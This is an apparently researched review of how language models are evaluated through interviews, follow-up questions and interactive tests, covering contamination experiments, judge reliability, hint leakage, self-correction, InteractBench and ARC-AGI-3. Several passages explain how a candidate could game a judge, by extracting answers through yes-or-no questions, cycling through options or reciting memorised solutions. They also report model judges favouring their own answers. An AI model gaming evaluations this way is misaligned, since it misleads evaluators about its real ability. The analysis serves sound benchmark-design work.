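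The contaminated models most likely scored 10 to 15 points below the control because the extra training made them worse at conversation. In the model with contaminated pretraining, the accuracy of replies fell by 10.9 points, relevance by 18.8 and conciseness by 21.6. The judge also ended more of the contaminated models' interviews early, because the models went off topic or kept repeating themselves. The researchers conclude that contamination adds nothing to a model's understanding and may even harm it, but memorising some answers should leave both understanding and the interview score unchanged.

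Another experiment in the study supports this explanation. Yu and colleagues trained the control model on 80 examples from MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, with answers written by GPT-4. None of the examples concerned ARC-Challenge, and the model's accuracy on that benchmark stayed at about 52%. Its ARC-Challenge interview score still fell from 62.6 to 57.5, half the drop that occurred when the researchers leaked the test answers in fine-tuning.

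Chat training can also raise interview scores more than benchmark scores. Meta's chat version was only 5 points more accurate than the control on the benchmark but scored 11.6 points higher in the interviews. An outsider who saw a high benchmark score and a mediocre interview score therefore couldn't tell whether the model had memorised the test or had poor chat training.

Of the seven models that Yu and colleagues interviewed, Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, had the highest average accuracy on the five benchmarks (75.4%, compared with 72.1% for GPT-3.5). But it scored 74.3 in the interviews, compared with 92.1 for GPT-3.5. The researchers suspected contamination. They may have been right, but Yi-6B also came last of the seven on MT-Bench, which doesn't use questions from those benchmarks, so its low interview score may have another explanation.

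### Follow-ups with right and wrong answers

An examiner can reduce the influence of conversational polish by asking follow-up questions that have definite answers. Several later frameworks, including *MACEval* (2025), have kept the interview format. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the contamination experiment in *JudgeAgent*, using follow-ups with definite answers.

In JudgeAgent, the candidate first answers three benchmark questions. GPT-4.1 picks out their main terms, such as "closed abdominal injury", and looks for related passages in the benchmark's reference texts. It uses these passages to write a new question with an answer, for up to three rounds. The difficulty of each new question depends on the candidate's average score so far. A correct answer earns 1 point for an easy question, 1.5 for a medium one and 2 for a hard one, and benchmark questions without a difficulty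 label count as medium. An average of up to 0.5 leads to an easy follow-up, an average above 0.5 and up to 1 leads to a medium one, and anything higher leads to a hard one. If all three opening questions are medium, a candidate that answers one correctly averages 0.5 and gets an easy follow-up, while one that answers all three correctly averages 1.5 and gets a hard one.

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on the test questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and from MultiHop-RAG, which asks about news articles. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with the range over the three rounds of follow-ups:

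| Model | MedQA, original questions | MedQA, follow-ups | News, original questions | News, follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +20.4 | −4.4 to −1.9 | +39.7 | +0.6 to +1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | +4.8 | −6.8 to −5.0 | +32.7 | −6.0 to −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +8.3 | 0.0 to +0.3 | +42.6 | +3.3 to +6.0 |

This is better evidence than KIEval's that leaked answers bring little benefit in follow-ups, because the models could not lose marks for rambling. The lower scores for Llama and Mistral suggest that the training did some damage here too. Qwen's gain on news follow-ups may reflect real knowledge, since the follow-ups draw on the same articles as the questions it was trained on.

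The adjustable difficulty complicates the comparison, though. If GPT-4.1 set the difficulty separately for each version of a model, the contaminated version would have faced harder follow-ups because it would have answered more opening questions correctly. Equal accuracy on the follow-ups would then mean that the contaminated version had done better. Giving both versions the same follow-ups would remove the problem.

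### Rewriting the opening question

In the interview framework of *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o acts as examiner and rewrites the benchmark question before the interview begins. It then marks the candidate's answer, gives hints if the answer is wrong, and finally asks a follow-up question. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o usually replaces a number with an unknown. In one problem, a two-pound cake needs 1.5 cups of flour and the candidate has to work out how much two five-pound cakes need. In the new version the two-pound cake needs y cups, so the answer changes from 7.5 to 5y. In another problem, Betty's parents give her 15 dollars and she needs 5 more. If they gave her x dollars instead, she would need 50 − 3x more, and a candidate that had memorised 5 would get the question wrong.

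To test this, Kim and colleagues trained two small open models, OLMoE and Zephyr, on different mixtures of data with and without the MATH test questions. These are their accuracies on the original and rewritten questions:

| Training data | OLMoE, original | OLMoE, rewritten | Zephyr, original | Zephyr, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test questions (average of three models) | 8% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
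| MATH test questions | 84% | 8% | 61% | 10% |
| MATH test and training questions | 77% | 15% | 64% | 17% |
| MATH test questions and general instructions | 56% | 12% | 19% | 9% |
| MATH test questions and GSM8K | 75% | 10% | 42% | 8% |

The reported averages for the contaminated OLMoE models are 69% on the original questions and 12% on the rewritten ones, although the table's four scores on the original questions average 73%. With either figure, rewriting removed most of the contaminated models' advantage. They still did somewhat better than the clean models, perhaps because they had learned something about how to solve such problems.

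All of the improvement comes from changing the opening question. Kim and colleagues could have got the same result from a static test in which each model answered the rewritten question once, much as VarBench does by changing the numbers in questions. The experiment is good evidence for rewriting questions, but it doesn't show whether dialogue helps, because the published contamination results do not include the contaminated models' answers to follow-ups.

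Rewriting can also make a question much harder, or even impossible to answer as intended. GPT-4o's instructions tell it to remove key information and allow it to use vague words in place of numbers. One original problem gives the number

√(104√6 + 468√10 + 144√15 + 2006)

and says that it equals a√2 + b√3 + c√5 for some whole numbers a, b and c. The task is to find their product. GPT-4o replaced the four numbers with x, y, z and w. A candidate can still answer with a formula, √(xyz/8), but nothing tells it to, and Llama 3.1 70B guessed that a, b and c were all 1. This helps to explain why even clean models did worse on the rewritten questions.

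### Follow-ups that are too easy

When a candidate model solves a MATH problem, GPT-4o is instructed to find out whether the candidate understands the solution or has memorised it. This part of the framework most resembles an oral examination. When GPT-4o was the candidate, it answered 99% of these follow-up questions correctly, and the other five models answered between 82% and 91% correctly.

The questions asked candidates to explain what they had already written, so few failed. A typical question asked how the candidate had worked out someone's rate of water consumption per mile. The solution was already in the conversation, so the candidate only had to reword it. A model that had recited a memorised solution could do this almost as well as one that had derived it. If reciting models pass 90% of the time and deriving models 99%, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1.1, so a pass hardly changes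 the odds that the model derived its solution.

After a failure, GPT-4o asked a different kind of question, about a concept or calculation the candidate seemed to have got wrong. When GPT-4o was itself the candidate, its success rate dropped to 17%. The gap between 99% and 17% is therefore partly due to the different questions.

Even an easy follow-up question can show that a model's explanation doesn't support its answer, if the examiner reads the explanation carefully. With the examiner's help, Llama 3.1 70B found a = 13, b = 4 and c = 18 in the square-root problem. GPT-4o then asked how to get these values from ab = 52, ac = 234 and bc = 72. Llama divided 234 by 52 and got 9/4 instead of 9/2. This led it to b² = 32, which makes b about 5.66, but it wrote that b = 4, "since b is a positive integer". It forced the derivation to end with the correct value it already had from earlier in the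 conversation.

GPT-4o, the judge, called the explanation "generally correct". It missed the false square root and objected to a step, multiplying b by 2, that does not appear in Llama's printed reply. Llama's revised explanation still contained b² = 32. The follow-up had produced good evidence against understanding, but the judge failed to detect it.

### How far to trust the judge

Yu and colleagues checked KIEval's judge against three people, who rated replies from 100 conversations on the same scale of 1 to 4. The judge's overall marks correlated with the average human rating at 0.81, compared with 0.52 for MT-Bench's marking method. The three raters agreed with one another moderately well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1).

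The correlation is weaker evidence of the judge's reliability than it appears. The seven candidates ranged from GPT-3.5 to the much weaker MPT-7B, so a judge could get a high correlation just by telling good models from bad ones. The raters were also members of the research team, although they had not seen the replies before. Most importantly, they rated one round at a time. Nobody checked how well the judge detects whether a later reply contradicts an earlier one or merely repeats it, which is what an interview is supposed to reveal.

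When Claude 3 Opus marked the same ARC-Challenge interviews as GPT-4, it ranked the two candidates in the same order but gave both higher scores. The score for Llama 2 7B's chat version rose from 74.4 to 91.0, and GPT-3.5's rose from 95.5 to 98.7, so the gap between them shrank from 21 points to 8. Changing the judge affected the Llama model's score more than contamination had affected scores in the other experiment, so KIEval scores are comparable only if they come from the same judge.

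Four of the researchers checked GPT-4o's work as the interviewer in Kim and colleagues' framework and approved 89.5% of its rewritten questions, 85.8% of its feedback and 93.8% of its follow-ups. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 73%, 58% and 62%. GPT-4o's mistakes included criticising things the candidate had got right, insisting on the official method, and asking about points the candidate had never raised. About 6% of its follow-ups were flawed, whereas GPT-4o as candidate failed only 1% of the MATH follow-ups it was asked after solving a problem. The interviewer's mistakes could therefore account for all of those failures.

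These mistakes tended to occur in the same interviews. If they had been independent, the share of interviews with correct feedback throughout would have fallen by about 9 points at the second turn and 18 at the third. It actually fell by 1.6 and 4 points. Most interviews therefore had correct feedback throughout, while a few went wrong early and stayed wrong, so extra rounds would do little to correct them.

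Results also varied between runs. Over five repetitions, the standard deviation of accuracy on MATH rose from 3.6 points at the first attempt to 7.0 at the fifth, and on hard MATH problems it reached 13.3. With a standard deviation of 7 points, two equally good models would differ by more than 10 points in about a third of single-run comparisons. On factual questions, the standard deviation fell from 2.4 to 0.8 points, so longer conversations do not always make results less stable.

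### What an answer key changes

Recent studies seem to conflict on whether the choice of model judge matters. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive model configurations mark answers to 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams. The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, judges did not favour their own model family, and stronger judges such as Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same marks.

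In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models that can process images marked one another's conversations, and changing the judge affected a score about as much as changing the candidate. Every model favoured itself, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the weakest model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports the same bias for answers to medical questions, where judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher on average than other judges did. KIEval used GPT-4 to judge seven models, six from other companies and one older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 came first, though it was probably the best of the seven anyway.

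Lin's results suggest one reason for the disagreement. Lin's judges normally had a marking guide with detailed criteria and the official answer. When Lin removed the criteria for 12 of the questions but kept the official answers, reliability barely changed (0.880 before and 0.888 after, where 1 means the judges were interchangeable). When Lin also removed the official answers, the judges became more generous and less able to tell good answers from bad ones, with reliability falling to 0.628 and the average score rising by 7.4% of full marks.

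KIEval's follow-ups have no answer key because the examiner generates them during the conversation. In the other two frameworks, the examiner writes an answer with each question, but those answers are only as reliable as the examiner. Judges also don't always follow the key they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the official answers with ones that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training, and even strong judges often graded by what they had learned instead of the key.

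Some questions about an interview have no clear answer key, such as whether a candidate has given up its position or only qualified it. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a model judge's decisions on this question agreed only modestly with people's (kappa 0.41 to 0.47), but two people judging the same 30 replies agreed no better (0.40). Most of the disagreements concerned partial concessions. An examiner could avoid many of these disagreements by asking the candidate to state its final answer.

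### When the candidate is stronger than its judge

Yu and colleagues assume that the judge is more capable than the candidate, and they acknowledge that this may not hold for advanced models. They use only questions that GPT-4 can answer, which supports the assumption for the opening question but not for the follow-ups. This filter also removes the hardest questions, which would best distinguish strong candidates. Scores were already close to the maximum in 2024. GPT-3.5 scored 96.2 out of 100 in interviews about MMLU, even though it answered only 58.2% of the full benchmark correctly. Part of that gap comes from the filter, but such a high score for GPT-3.5 would leave little room to rank the models of 2026.

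Judging an answer can be easier than producing one, so a weaker judge can still be useful, but its accuracy seems to fall on questions beyond its own ability. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model judge chose the better of two answers 87.7% of the time on questions where it could have improved the worse one unaided, and 72.2% of the time where it could not. Guessing would give 50%. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) similarly found that bigger models are generally more accurate both as candidates and as judges, although *Do Before You Judge* (2025) cites conflicting evidence on how closely the two abilities correlate.

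Even a judge with a constant error rate becomes less informative as candidates improve. Suppose it accepts 90% of right replies and 30% of wrong ones. If a share a of the candidate's replies are right, the share the judge accepts is

0.9a + 0.3(1 − a).

For two candidates, this gives:

| Replies that are right | Replies the judge accepts | Rejected replies that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 36% |
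| 98% | 89% | 88% |

The real gap of 18 points shrinks to 11. For the better candidate, seven out of eight apparent failures are the judge's mistakes, so reading them as signs of recall would nearly always be wrong.

The error rate may also rise, because strong candidates make subtler mistakes. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges had trouble assessing most of the failed programs from stronger models, whereas weaker models tended to fail in obvious ways. A strong candidate may also solve a problem by a method the judge doesn't recognise. Human examiners have the same difficulty, as the physicists behind TheoPhysEval found with GPT-6 Astra.

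For some subjects, a program can mark the answers. If the examiner asks how much Betty's parents would have to give for her to have exactly enough, a few lines of code can calculate the answer, 16.67 dollars, and can do the same for any price or savings the examiner chooses. The marking of that answer then doesn't depend on the judge's ability. However, the examiner has less freedom to improvise, because somebody has to write the code for each kind of follow-up before the interview starts. Yu and colleagues recommend task-specific checks for subjects such as mathematics and programming, and a model judge for the rest.

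## When the model asks or revises, and how much the examiner gives away

An examiner can also leave out information that the candidate needs, so that the candidate has to work out what is missing and ask for it. Reciting a stored answer to a complete question won't help. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several tests on this idea. One uses situation puzzles, which are short, odd stories with a hidden explanation. In one puzzle, a rude child knocks down a man called Ah Xing outside a primary school and taunts him, and Ah Xing is delighted. The explanation is that the child asked which class Ah Xing was in, and Ah Xing, who is nearly 30, is pleased to look so young.

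The candidate reads the story and has 20 rounds to explain it. In each round it can ask a yes-or-no question or propose a full explanation. The judge, a model that has the official explanation, answers questions with "yes", "no", "both" (part of the question is right and part is wrong) or "irrelevant". It marks a proposed explanation correct or incorrect. After a wrong explanation, the candidate can keep asking questions in the remaining rounds.

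The researchers tested six models on 46 puzzles. Without questions, all six scored 0%. These are some of the results with questions:

| Model | Puzzles solved | Share | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 14 | 30.4% | 19% to 45% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 | 17.4% | 9% to 31% |
| Qwen3-max | 2 | 4.3% | 1% to 15% |

The ranges are wide because 46 is a small sample. Gemini almost certainly does better than Qwen on puzzles like these, but its lead over GPT-5-mini is only six puzzles and could be luck.

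The zeros matter more than the ranking, because a model that had memorised a puzzle with its explanation should have been able to give the explanation immediately, and none did in 276 attempts. So the models probably didn't rely on recall to solve puzzles after asking questions. However, a model might have seen a story in training but need a few details before it can recall the ending. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the models had only one guess without questions but could propose several explanations when they were allowed to ask them. Letting them guess 20 times, with no reply except "incorrect", would show how much the questions contributed.

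In one published conversation, the candidate used a question to confirm its answer before submitting it. The narrator of the puzzle has always slept between his two brothers. One dies of illness, and the narrator then kills the other. The candidate found out that the narrator could no longer sleep because he was used to being squeezed from both sides. It wrongly proposed that he had put the body on his other side, then asked whether he had divided the body to put half on each side. The judge said yes, and the candidate submitted that as its answer. No earlier reply had contained the idea, so the candidate had to think of it.

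### Counting what the replies give away

A reply with four possible values carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information on average. If a candidate receives b bits in total, there are at most 2ᵇ different sets of replies, and each set can lead it to only one final answer. When N answers are equally likely, a candidate that knows nothing about the subject can therefore be right with a probability of at most

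min(1, 2ᵇ / N).

Two yes-or-no replies, or two bits, are enough to pick one of four options. The candidate can ask whether the answer is A or B, and then ask about one of the two that remain. If the answer to Betty's wallet problem could be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, seven replies would be enough, because 2⁷ is 128. The candidate could start by asking whether the answer is more than 50, and continue halving the range until it reached the correct answer, $5, without reading the problem.

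Situation puzzles are harder to solve by elimination, because there is no list of possible explanations to divide in half. Elimination is also little help in another test, where the candidate has to reproduce a web page from a vague description, because twenty yes-or-no replies provide at most 20 bits of information and a web page contains far more. Asking questions raised Grok-4.1-fast's score on that test only from 53.2 to 57.1, and Kimi-k2's from 48.9 to 49.0.

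Mathematics problems with short answers are much easier to give away. Yue and colleagues took 52 hard ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a test covering many academic subjects. The candidate could ask whether an intermediate claim was true or submit a solution, again for up to 20 rounds. For comparison, the researchers had each model write k separate solutions without any replies and counted a success if at least one was right. They chose k so that both methods used about the same number of tokens:

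| Model | Accuracy with questions | Tokens with questions | Tokens per separate solution | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-fast | 76.9% | 279 | 209 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.1% | 479 | 244 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 48.1% | 6,608 | 1,741 | 4 |
| Qwen3-max | 46.2% | 15,803 | 1,992 | 8 |
| Kimi-k2 | 34.6% | 3,430 | 1,702 | 2 |

Accuracy with separate solutions was roughly 20% to 50% lower. Yue and colleagues conclude that repeated sampling underestimates what models can do.

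The comparison matches the amount of text but not the amount of information, because the candidate could consult a judge that had the answer only when it was allowed to ask questions. On a question with four options, it could submit each option in turn and succeed by the fourth round, while a single guess would be right a quarter of the time. Humanity's Last Exam includes multiple-choice questions, so this may have happened. The match in tokens is also doubtful, because Grok's 279 tokens over several rounds look too few for hard mathematics. The count may leave out its hidden reasoning.

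The judge's replies can also give away the hardest part of a problem. In one problem, the candidate had to find which lists of numbers a particular operation can never turn into all zeros, and how many such lists there are. After five other questions, the candidate asked whether a list can be turned into all zeros exactly when it contains a 0 or a pair of opposite numbers. The judge said yes, which left only routine counting. The official solution needs a careful argument to establish that rule, but the candidate could skip it by guessing the rule and having the judge confirm it. Guessing the rule takes some mathematical sense, but it is a different skill from proving it.

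Grok was also the judge, so the model with the highest score was questioning a copy of itself. The researchers tried other judges with three of the other models, and DeepSeek's accuracy ranged from 34.6% to 48.1% depending on the judge. They didn't try other judges with Grok.

### Revising an answer after a hint

When the candidate has already given a wrong answer, an examiner's hints can give away more than two bits. In the interviews that Kim and colleagues built from MATH problems, GPT-4o gave the candidate feedback after each wrong answer and let it try again:

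| Candidate | First attempt | Second | Third | Initial mistakes repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.4% | 56.6% | 63.6% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.4% | 43.6% | 55.2% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.2% | 23.6% | 34.6% | 29% |

These gains could have occurred without the model learning from feedback. Only wrong answers led to another attempt, so the scores could rise but never fall. Extra attempts also give a model more chances to succeed by luck, even if the feedback is useless.

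The interviewer also had the correct answer and a worked solution. It had instructions not to disclose them but to give "progressively more specific hints". In one example, it told a candidate to evaluate the power, then subtract, then multiply and divide, then add the constant. This hint didn't reveal the answer, but it left the candidate little to do except the arithmetic.

Some of the feedback may only have made the question clearer. The interviewer had rewritten the problems beforehand, sometimes vaguely, and had instructions to explain any question the candidate seemed to misunderstand. GPT-4o scored 55.3% on the original problems, and its score on the second attempt at the rewritten ones only returned to about that level.

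Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found a clear case of this in an earlier experiment by other researchers. The task was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback made it clear that the model had to use them all. GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the concepts at first and 61.1% after revising. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the original instructions, the model covered 81.8% at the first attempt, and revising lowered that to 75.1%.

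### When nobody says whether the answer is right

Huang and colleagues' main experiment measured how much a model gains just from being stopped at the right time. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again, up to two times. In one version, the researchers used the answer key to stop the model as soon as it was right. In the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

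| Model and test | First answer | Stopped when right | After two reviews without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. The models were never told what was wrong, but the key kept them from changing right answers, and a request to try again signalled a mistake, the same kind of cue as in the Clever Hans effect.

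Guessing alone could produce gains of this size on CommonSenseQA, whose questions have five options. After a wrong answer, four options are left, and a model that tries two of them in turn at random will find the right one half the time. GPT-3.5 would then go from 75.8% to 75.8 + 24.2/2 = 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached. GPT-4 would reach 91.0%, well above its actual 85.5%. The improvements on this test therefore provide hardly any evidence that the models could find their own mistakes.

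The models could sometimes correct their own answers on GSM8K. In one problem, GPT-3.5 twice subtracted the guests who wouldn't turn up to a party, and calculated that the gift bags would cost 18 dollars. On review, it identified a mistake and arrived at the right answer, 24 dollars. In another, it correctly calculated that a man would spend 75 dollars on yogurt, then reported a mistake that wasn't there.

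The fall from 75.8% to 41.8% may partly reflect the prompt, since asking a model to find problems with its answer implies that there are some. GPT-4 Turbo's scores on GSM8K fell by at most 3.5 points under three differently worded prompts, on a sample of only 200 questions. The conclusion is also dated as a general claim about language models. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues the opposite, and Lee's small Qwen models repaired many of their mistakes after an uninformative challenge when they had enough space to write a longer reply.

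### Controls for a revision test

To find out what feedback contributes, an examiner can vary it while keeping the number of attempts the same. Suppose the candidate answers 20 to Betty's problem because it has got her grandparents' gift wrong. The examiner could compare these replies:

| Reply | What the examiner learns |
|---|---|
| "Please check your answer", after right and wrong answers alike | How often the candidate repairs or spoils an answer unaided |
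| "Check how much her grandparents give" | How much a true hint adds |
| "You forgot that her parents' gift is a loan" | How readily the candidate accepts a false correction |

The effect of the hint is the difference between the repair rates after the hint and after the uninformative reply. If a candidate repairs 30% of its mistakes after the uninformative reply and 35% after the hint, the hint has added only 5 percentage points. The false correction shows whether the candidate checks feedback against the problem, and the examiner should give it after right answers as well as wrong ones. If the hints were always true, a candidate that followed every hint without checking would look excellent.

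An examiner that doesn't know the answer can't leak it, either through hints or through its choice of when to ask again. Wang and colleagues' debate opponent wasn't given the answer. But even without the answer key, a much stronger model could solve the problem itself and give the answer away, so a copy of the candidate would be a better examiner.

The examiner also has to account for the extra attempts. When Huang and colleagues had several copies of GPT-3.5 debate GSM8K problems, accuracy reached 83.0% with nine responses per problem, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%, so the debate's improvement over a single answer is not evidence that the discussion helped.

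### Programs that ask the questions

A simple program that answers the candidate's questions can't give hints by accident. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects 322 programming-contest problems that work this way. The model writes a program that queries a second program, the interactor, which holds the hidden data and limits the number of queries.

In one problem, the interactor hides a row of eight digits, each 0 or 1, and the solver has to find the third zero. The solver can ask for the sum of any stretch of the row. If the first four digits add up to 2, two of them are zeros, so the third zero must be in the second half. The solver can then keep halving the stretch that contains it. Using replies this way is legitimate here because the task is to work out an efficient series of questions.

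For some problems, the rules let the interactor choose the hidden data as it goes along, provided the data fit all its earlier replies. It then has no fixed answer to leak. A lucky guess is also less likely to succeed, because the interactor can choose whichever permitted reply leaves the most possibilities open.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 55.4% of the problems with a single program and GPT-5.2 solved 54.2%. On the hard problems, they solved 36.7% and 34.0%. To measure the effect of hiding the data, the researchers gave some models 150 of the problems in two forms, one in which the model's program received all the data at the start and one in which it had to ask for the data. GPT-5.2 solved 76.7% with the data revealed and 51.1% with it hidden. Models can also rank differently on the two forms. Qwen3-14B did better without its reasoning mode than with it when the data was revealed (18.0% compared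 with 9.3%), but worse when the data was hidden (1.1% compared with 5.6%).

InteractBench is less resistant to recall than the situation puzzles. A good strategy for finding the hidden data still works when the data change, and people publish solutions to contest problems, so a model could pass by submitting a program it had memorised. The gap for GPT-5.2 is some evidence against widespread recitation, since the published programs solve the interactive form and should have helped most with that form.

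The researchers looked for contamination by calculating each model's average score on all problems from a given year onwards, then repeating this with later starting years. They found no sudden drop, but this method would hide one. If a model had memorised every problem from before 2024 and none from later, the average would decline gradually as the older problems were excluded, then level off.

The benchmark does provide a fair test of revision. Li and colleagues gave models up to five attempts, either as fresh programs or as revisions after reports of what had gone wrong. All five models did better with fresh attempts. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 70.5% of the problems with fresh attempts and 67.7% with revisions. Feedback helped to remove errors such as code that wouldn't compile, but most of the remaining failures were wrong answers.

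### A test without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based games instead of dialogue, but the candidate still has to find out what it needs to know. According to the report that introduced the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), nobody tells the candidate the rules or the objective. It has to act, watch what changes, and work out what counts as winning. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while leading AI models scored under 1%.

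| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes that model's score on the standard setup.

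The two setups differ in what the model retains. In the standard setup, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's difficulty in learning as it played to the lack of these features. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports the two scores separately because they measure different things.

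The adapted setup returns the model's own thoughts to it and adds no information about the game. By contrast, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) gave the model a description before every game, which included the objective, that later levels usually extend earlier ones, and that the same actions always have the same results. A model that started with this description would have less to discover, so its score wouldn't be comparable with the official ones.

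According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on the first version of ARC-AGI, which had no interaction, stayed below 20% for five years. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster, from under 1% to 100% in eight months.

Memorised solutions do not explain this well. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on a semi-private set of games, and the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It also recorded the rules it discovered in a compact shorthand that it devised. One would expect both results from a player that works the games out. Developers may still have trained their models on the public games or on imitations of them, which would teach a model how such games tend to work without giving it any particular solution. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but says that nobody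 knows how robust the ability is. Testing the model on games with a quite different kind of rule would be a good way to find out.

A test can therefore resist memorisation and still stop being difficult within months. Its novelty makes success better evidence of reasoning, but a model that fails may still have had the ability at the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly partly because the setup discarded its reasoning. Problems with vision may also have contributed to the early failures, and *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the games that separate working out the rules from reading the grid. Gemini-3-flash's 30.4% on the situation puzzles comes from a small, fast model that predates these gains, so it is probably a poor guide to what the best models could do with the same 20 questions now.
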